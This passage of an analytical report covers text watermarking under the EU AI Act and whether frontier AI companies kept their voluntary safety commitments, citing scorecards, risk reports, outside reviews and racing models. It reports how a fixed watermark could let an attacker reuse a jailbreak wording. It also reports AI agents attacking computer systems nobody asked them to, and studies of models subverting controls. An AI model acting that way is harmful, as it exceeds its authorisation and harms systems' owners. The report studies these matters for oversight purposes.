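The effect of watermarking on safety is less settled. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) reports research suggesting that a watermark can make a model less secure. This could happen even if the watermark left the average probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time. Under Aaronson's rule, the same wording and key always produce the same answer, so an attacker who found a wording that worked could reuse it and succeed every time. This is only one way the problem might arise, but developers could test for it.

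Stan objects that the watermark applies to work that the law exempts. The European Commission gives grammar correction as an example of exempt editing, but Claude's watermark applies to any words Claude chooses, including corrections. In practice, a detector would usually miss light proofreading. If Claude changed ten words of a 200-word email, and each change was a choice between two equally likely words, Aaronson's score would rise by 5, while chance moves it by about 14. The objection is much stronger for translation, where Claude chooses every word. Lawyers at CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, object to the same mismatch, saying that text watermarks include both too much and too little.

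Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) treats false accusations as a greater concern than bad prose, because people who dislike AI could use a detector to attack those who used AI reasonably.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 short homework answers, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. At OpenAI's rates for 200-token passages, the detector would catch 80 of these and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about one accusation in ten would be false. If the cheats had changed a quarter of the words, it would catch 17 and still flag 9 honest pupils, so about a third of the accusations would be false. A school with longer essays could set a stricter threshold and do much better, but it still couldn't use the detector to determine whether a pupil had asked ChatGPT for an essay or a translation.

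### What companies had shipped by 2 December

The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. That day, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Aaronson told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detectors for the public.

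| Company | Text marked by default | Who can check for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since 2024 | At first, journalists and other early testers |
| Anthropic | Most Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, for eligible users in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

In November, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 18 models. For 14 of them, text watermarks applied both in Anthropic's own products and through its cloud partners, with the last Amazon customers due to get them by 10 November. On one of the 14, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark could fail if a developer changed the settings that control the randomness of word choice. The other four models, all older, had only one of the three forms of marking on the list.

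OpenAI had done less. It announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October and promised to bring it to ChatGPT and Codex in the EU over the following weeks. A month later, the Japanese company Timewell (2026) still described the position as "EU-first, rolling out". Developers anywhere in the world who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. Text from other companies' products could therefore lack watermarks, as images from such products often do. xAI instead leaves Grok's watermark on unless a developer opts out.

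OpenAI says its watermark matched or beat the others it tested, including SynthID for text, but the documents it released in October contain no figures for the comparison. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company kept its detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives, although anyone can use its checking tool for images and audio.

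Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" because a provider can fully meet its duty without telling the reader anything. Some products mark text by default, but no product makes the mark visible to the end user.

Making the detectors public would create the same detection dilemma as with images, and would make the false accusations Techdirt warns about much easier. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that only the provider can add but anyone can check with a public key. These would prevent outsiders from forging a mark, but anyone trying to remove one could still use the public check to see when they had succeeded. The companies have so far chosen to restrict access, which protects honest users but leaves readers unable to check text themselves.

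### Did a common rule remove the cost of going first?

OpenAI's conduct in the EU is consistent with the idea that it withheld its watermark because it risked losing users to rivals that didn't use one. It announced a watermark once every provider in the EU had the same duty to mark AI-written text. But that duty also brought the threat of a fine. OpenAI could have changed its mind because its rivals had to comply too or because it could be fined, and its conduct in the EU alone isn't enough to tell which.

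Conduct in the United States is a better test, because companies face no comparable fine there and even California's act leaves out text. OpenAI would not be going first there either, since Anthropic and xAI adopted watermarks that apply worldwide and Google had marked Gemini's text for two years. If fear of moving alone had been the main obstacle, OpenAI should now be willing to turn on its watermark for Americans. Instead, it has declined to make the watermark a global default "at launch", saying that a regional start gives it "room to learn".

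This suggests that the fine was at least partly responsible. OpenAI may doubt, as it says, that text watermarks are reliable enough, or it may see an advantage in selling unmarked text while its competitors mark theirs. Either way, an agreement among companies to start on the same day would probably not have been enough.

Two months is a short time, and OpenAI has left open the option of extending the watermark beyond Europe. If it does so in the United States without a law requiring it, the disadvantage of going first will look like the main reason it waited so long. If the watermark is still limited to Europe in late 2027, while rivals mark text everywhere, it will seem more likely that OpenAI was waiting for the threat of a fine.

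## How to check whether frontier AI companies kept their safety promises

Watermarking was one of eight promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Several of the others dealt with worse dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Anyone can post an AI picture and see whether it gets labeled, but most of the evidence about these other promises stays inside the companies. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish, how their promises change between versions, and the few reviewers they let in.

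### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to make the White House commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who find flaws, marks on AI-made sound and images, and public reports on what each major model can do. The last two commitments, to research social risks and to use AI for society's greatest challenges, were much vaguer.

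The companies' promises to the White House covered only some models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July version as covering models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. For companies that joined in September, the promises covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. A smaller or cheaper model could fall outside both versions.

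The second set of promises came on 21 May 2024, at a summit the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and China's Zhipu among the 16 companies that signed. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state how much risk the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports the strongest promise, which was not to develop or deploy a system if the company could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that 20 organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

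The Seoul promise is easier to check than most because it asked for a particular document by a particular date.

### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's rulebook for models that might cause severe harm. It usually works in four steps.

1. The company names the abilities it fears, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or automating AI research.
2. It sets a threshold for each, meaning the level of ability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough.
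3. It tests each new model to see whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If the model has, or if the company cannot rule it out, the company adds stronger safeguards before going further.

Anthropic followed these steps in May 2025. Its tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon, so the company released the model with stricter protections against misuse and theft. Its framework required these protections even though the company was not yet sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

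The company chooses the threshold, designs the test and decides whether the model has passed, so it can be generous to itself at each step. Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had "saturated", meaning that models scored so well that the results no longer separated a capable model from a dangerous one. The decision then depends much more on the opinions of the company's own staff.

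Companies can also change their thresholds. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but anyone checking whether it kept to its framework has to use the version in force when it made the decision, and then ask separately whether the revision weakened the promise.

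### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored all 16 companies using documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

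The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69.0%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Those eight still had 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better.

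Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but that cannot be right. It also reports that no company got full marks on the three indicators, so the other five could have scored at most two out of three each, and the average across all 16 could not have exceeded 20.8%.

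A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. This difference matters most for weight security, because describing defences in detail would help thieves. However, Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described their access controls, so the other companies could probably have disclosed something. Some of the 11 companies also had few valuable weights to protect, since they mostly used other companies' models.

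Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government.

Companies scored highest on watermarking and provenance, averaging 92.2%, but many got full marks because they made no image or audio models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%. Meta also got full marks, even though the later audits of its generator and platforms found many gaps. Companies get credit under the rubric for having a marking system, regardless of how many images it marks.

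### Who published a framework

In March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, but the other eight of the 20 signatories were not on METR's list.

That count is a little generous because it includes xAI, whose document was marked as a draft. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months. The final version came out in August 2025, half a year after the summit. If the draft doesn't count, 11 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the time of METR's count, and xAI was late.

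Two signatories, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral, had promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025. When the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Z.ai still had not published one. The index also recommended that Mistral publish a full framework.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read the evidence, which included the companies' answers to a survey, and graded each area from A to F. The table shows the overall grades and those for the two areas closest to the Seoul promises, from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. In the index, "existential safety" means plans to prevent the most extreme outcomes, such as people losing control of AI.

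| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta's grade had risen from D to D+, while OpenAI's had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's and DeepSeek's from D to F.

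Unlike Wang and colleagues' scores, these grades reflect whether reviewers thought a company's practices were good enough, so a company that promised little could keep every promise and still fail. DeepSeek, for instance, had signed neither set of commitments. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions. The institute has campaigned for a pause in frontier AI development, and some reviewers are campaigners themselves. Someone who thinks the risks are smaller would probably give higher grades on the same evidence.

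The detailed findings are more useful for checking promises. The reviewers could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without its executives' agreement. They also asked OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Crossing a threshold may have very little effect if the people responsible for the launch can overrule the safety decision.

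### Late and missing model reports

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it publishes a full report when a model becomes generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and said none was needed because the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

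Whether the companies broke their promises depends on the wording. The White House commitment required reports on significant new models within its scope but set no deadline. OpenAI's answer fits the text fairly well, since GPT-4.1 was not clearly more powerful than everything else on the market. Google's answer is weaker because Gemini 2.5 Pro topped several rankings when it came out and the public could already use it, so calling it experimental did little to reduce the risk. Still, Google did publish its report after a three-week delay. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, and although it had promised transparency at Seoul, that promise set no timetable for each model.

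The lack of a deadline was a serious flaw in the promise, because a report that comes after the release can't help anyone decide whether the release is safe.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

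Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before OpenAI's did. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, its own contribution to the risk would be small, so it might lower its required safeguards. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind made a related argument in its February 2025 framework, that its protections would be effective for society only if all relevant developers provided similar ones.

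A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are inadequate is reasonable up to a point. If anyone can already download a model that gives good instructions for making a weapon, withholding a second one protects few people. But the company judging the rival's safeguards gains from finding them inadequate. Suppose four companies have such a clause and a fifth releases a dangerous model. All four may then relax their safeguards, and each can say that it added little to the risk, even though attackers now have five models to choose from and need a flaw in only one.

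Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor on the index's panel, said companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than OpenAI's text, which rules out adjustments that meaningfully increase severe risk. But only OpenAI would decide whether it had met that condition.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, in February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pause alone. It separated what the company would do regardless of what other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. It also added regular public risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviews of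 them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors moved ahead quickly. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility.

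These are reasons for thinking that the old promise was a mistake, but they don't show that Anthropic kept it. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it binds a company when pausing has become expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that point came closer. But it changed the policy openly and explained why, so outsiders could see what they had lost. If a company had instead kept the old wording and quietly interpreted it so that it no longer required a pause, the change would have been harder to detect.

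The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and they urged Anthropic to reverse what they called its "walk-back". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from their report that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments built a lasting replacement.

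### What METR found at Anthropic

The new risk reports give outsiders specific claims to check. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), an earlier trial of the format, rated the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting against their developers' intentions as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the corresponding rating from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that gap themselves, so the report provided evidence against the company that would not have appeared in any scorecard.

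METR has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from models automating research was very low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August edition for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable of catastrophic damage, and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version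 also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, the rating could become wrong as soon as the models improve, without any change in how Anthropic behaves.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Publishing such criticism counts in Anthropic's favour, but the reviewers knew about the veto when they wrote it.

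In November METR published two more documents, based on much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust METR on the points that matter most.

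### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). By then it had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

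Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of the company's own tests for problems such as deception.

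| Outside check | What the reviewers can see | What the company can do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Redact any non-public information (Anthropic removed most of the best evidence) |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but not veto |
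| Assessors inside OpenAI | What each agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the "employee level" access he promised with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI plausibly met the looser White House Accord but seems to be retreating from what Altman said. He also praises the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how much to trust a reassuring result.

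Some critics reject the whole arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority. The charge of closeness is harder to reconcile with METR's published criticism of Anthropic in February and October. As for staffing, six people are too few to monitor a whole company but enough to check whether it did a particular thing it said it had done.

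### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was meant mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

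Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could therefore erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor. It would probably give the world less than six extra weeks before someone builds a dangerous model, because Anthropic's rivals could keep training and any of them might build one first.

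A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training schedule. METR could probably find out by comparing the planned start of the run with the company's computing records, if it has access to both.

The delay went beyond what Anthropic's revised policy clearly required. A company can evidently act cautiously without having promised to, but nobody could have relied on it to do so, and Anthropic could end the delay at any time without breaking a promise.

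### Which promises have become law

Parts of the White House and Seoul commitments are now law in the EU, California and New York.

| Law | Start | Main duties on the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
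| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 adds the deadline that the White House commitments lacked. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, so a three-week delay like Google's would now be hard to defend. A company might still argue that an early release was mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment. The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks.

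Each company still writes its own framework, and SB 53 lets a company change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that fears a fine therefore has a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, accuses Anthropic of doing this. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defends this document, too, as necessary for flexibility. He also points out that Anthropic supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

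In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before 2026, such a dispute could have damaged only OpenAI's reputation. Now a court might have to decide what the framework means, though only California's attorney general can bring the case.

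The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the code on marking content, comes closest to the central Seoul promise. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to proceed only if they judge a model's severe risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which may include withholding the model. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. By December 2026, the European Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months, and New York's duties had not yet begun.

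A federal law could strengthen these rules or override some of them. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled it better. In his November essay, he proposed federal rules that would cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that any such law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

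## Testing whether the provenance lessons carry over to frontier AI safety

Someone who wants to apply the provenance experience to frontier AI safety has to defend an argument like this:

1. Voluntary provenance standards spread where adopters gained from them and stalled where adopters lost.
2. Frontier AI safety commitments give companies a similar mix of gains and losses.
3. Without a law, safety commitments will therefore stall at the same points.

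The claim about provenance holds up fairly well, but safety commitments differ from provenance standards in several respects. Most of these differences make demanding safety promises even harder to sustain without a law. Promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a document, may do better than the argument suggests.

### Did gains and losses decide who adopted?

The idea that companies adopt provenance standards when they stand to gain fits almost any outcome, because one can usually find a gain after a company adopts a standard and a loss after it refuses. It fits Adobe and the camera makers, which could sell provenance features and adopted early, as well as small image generators, which gained little from marking their output and mostly didn't. It also fits Google's early text watermark, but that explanation came only after Google had adopted the watermark.

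Better evidence comes from cases where the incentive changed while the technology stayed the same. OpenAI turned on its text watermark for users in the EU but not for those in the United States. American phone carriers exchanged few signed calls until Congress intervened. Instagram fits this pattern less well, because its labelling improved sharply before any of the new laws required it. Incentives are a good guide to what most companies did, but they don't explain every case.

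### Six points of comparison

| | Media provenance | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Network benefit | Marks become more useful as others adopt | Small, because a careless company also benefits from its rivals' caution |
| Cost of compliance | A small processing step, and some lost engagement | Anything from writing a report to delaying a model for months |
| Can outsiders check cheaply? | Yes, with a few files and accounts | Only what companies publish |
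| Number of actors needed | Hundreds, from camera makers to social networks | Perhaps ten developers |
| Does one holdout undo the rest? | Partly, because forgers can use it | Partly or almost entirely, depending on the risk |
| Can the harm be reversed? | Sometimes | Not in the worst cases |

Only the number of actors clearly favours voluntary safety commitments.

The difficulty of checking is a serious problem because a company that breaks a promise unseen keeps its reputation. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems while they are in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Three of the 20 ratings for self-regulation are "blocked" because the measures need a trusted third party to vouch for what a company reports. The paper defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier, so this result is partly true by definition. The assessors now working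 inside Anthropic and OpenAI fill some of the gap.

Government involvement doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check compliance either. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. While the framework remains confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed it.

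How long a legislature should wait before acting depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed. With media provenance, waiting to see whether uptake levelled off was reasonable because the delay mostly meant more unlabelled pictures. Waiting for an AI safety commitment to fail could mean waiting for a disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

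Acting too early also has drawbacks. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. A legislature can avoid some of this problem by requiring tests and incident reports early and delaying limits on development until the extra time would be useful.

### The adoption model without a network benefit

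In the model of adoption, b is a company's private benefit, c is its cost, d is what it loses if no rival adopts, n is the network benefit and pL is the expected legal penalty. If n = 0, the tipping share becomes

s* = 1 + (c − b − pL) / d

The tipping share exceeds 100% whenever the cost is greater than the private benefit plus the expected penalty, so the company stays out even if every rival has adopted. With the illustrative values b = 1, c = 2 and d = 4, and no legal threat, the tipping share is 125%. It was 71% when the same company had a network benefit of 3.

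Anthropic is surely safer if Google is careful, but it gets that benefit whether or not it is careful itself. The benefit therefore gives Anthropic no reason to adopt, which is why n is set to zero. Suppose each company gains 3 from its rivals' caution. If all of them adopt, each ends up with 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, and if none do, each gets 0. A company that stays out while the others adopt gets 3. Every company prefers universal adoption to none, yet each does better by staying out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same comparison to the AI companies.

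As with marking, a law that binds everyone can work with a smaller penalty. An expected penalty above 1 would be enough here, compared with 5 for a company acting alone.

The pessimistic result depends on c being larger than b, and nobody has measured either. If the private benefit were 3 instead of 1, the tipping share would fall to 75%. The cost also varies widely between promises. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time, while a company that holds back a finished model could lose its lead. Most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, but four leading developers later weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which fits this difference.

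Companies could also create a network benefit by sharing their safety methods, which would leave each new adopter with less to work out. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that companies coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. In the example, a network benefit only slightly above 1 would bring the tipping share below 100%. Sharing methods might achieve this for tests of dangerous abilities, but it would do much less for a promise to delay a model, because most of the burden is lost time.

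### What one cautious company can achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models that lost time in more detail. Several equal companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all. Each company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

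Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three, they would accept the month for a reduction of only 0.25%.

| Who slows down | Probability of catastrophe |
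|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One company of three | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 6% |

When one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up to take advantage. But this achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

Gan's formula also gives a rough estimate of a single holdout's effect. The cumulative hazard is 1.39 for a company at full speed and 0.06 for one at the common pace, and the industry's hazard is the average across companies. If two companies kept to the common pace and the third stayed at full speed, the average would be 0.50, which corresponds to a 39% probability of catastrophe (1 − e^−0.50). The holdout would undo about half of the benefit of the common pace. For a danger such as instructions for making a weapon,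 one careless company might undo nearly all of the benefit, because an attacker needs only one model that will help.

These numbers aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then chose the strength of the contest to produce that level of spending, so the model can't be evidence that companies race this hard. With a starting probability of 25%, a racing company's threshold drops from 33 times that of a common rule to about 7 times. The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race.

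Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, will slow development. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, but none of these measures limits speed. If the accord led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the modeled risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even after the companies cancelled part of the gain by racing faster. Audits could still be worthwhile, because a 21-point fall is large.

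Foreign developers are a further problem for any promise that covers only American companies. In his November essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which an American lead of that size can't provide without an international agreement. An American law would have the same limitation.

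### The case against pessimism

Companies may have stronger private reasons for caution than b = 1 implies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The only evidence is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from the story, but the mechanism is plausible because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy.

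Safety-minded employees also press companies from inside, though they don't always succeed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. When AI company employees campaigned for a slowdown in July 2026, their letter asked for a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026), not simply for their own employers to go first.

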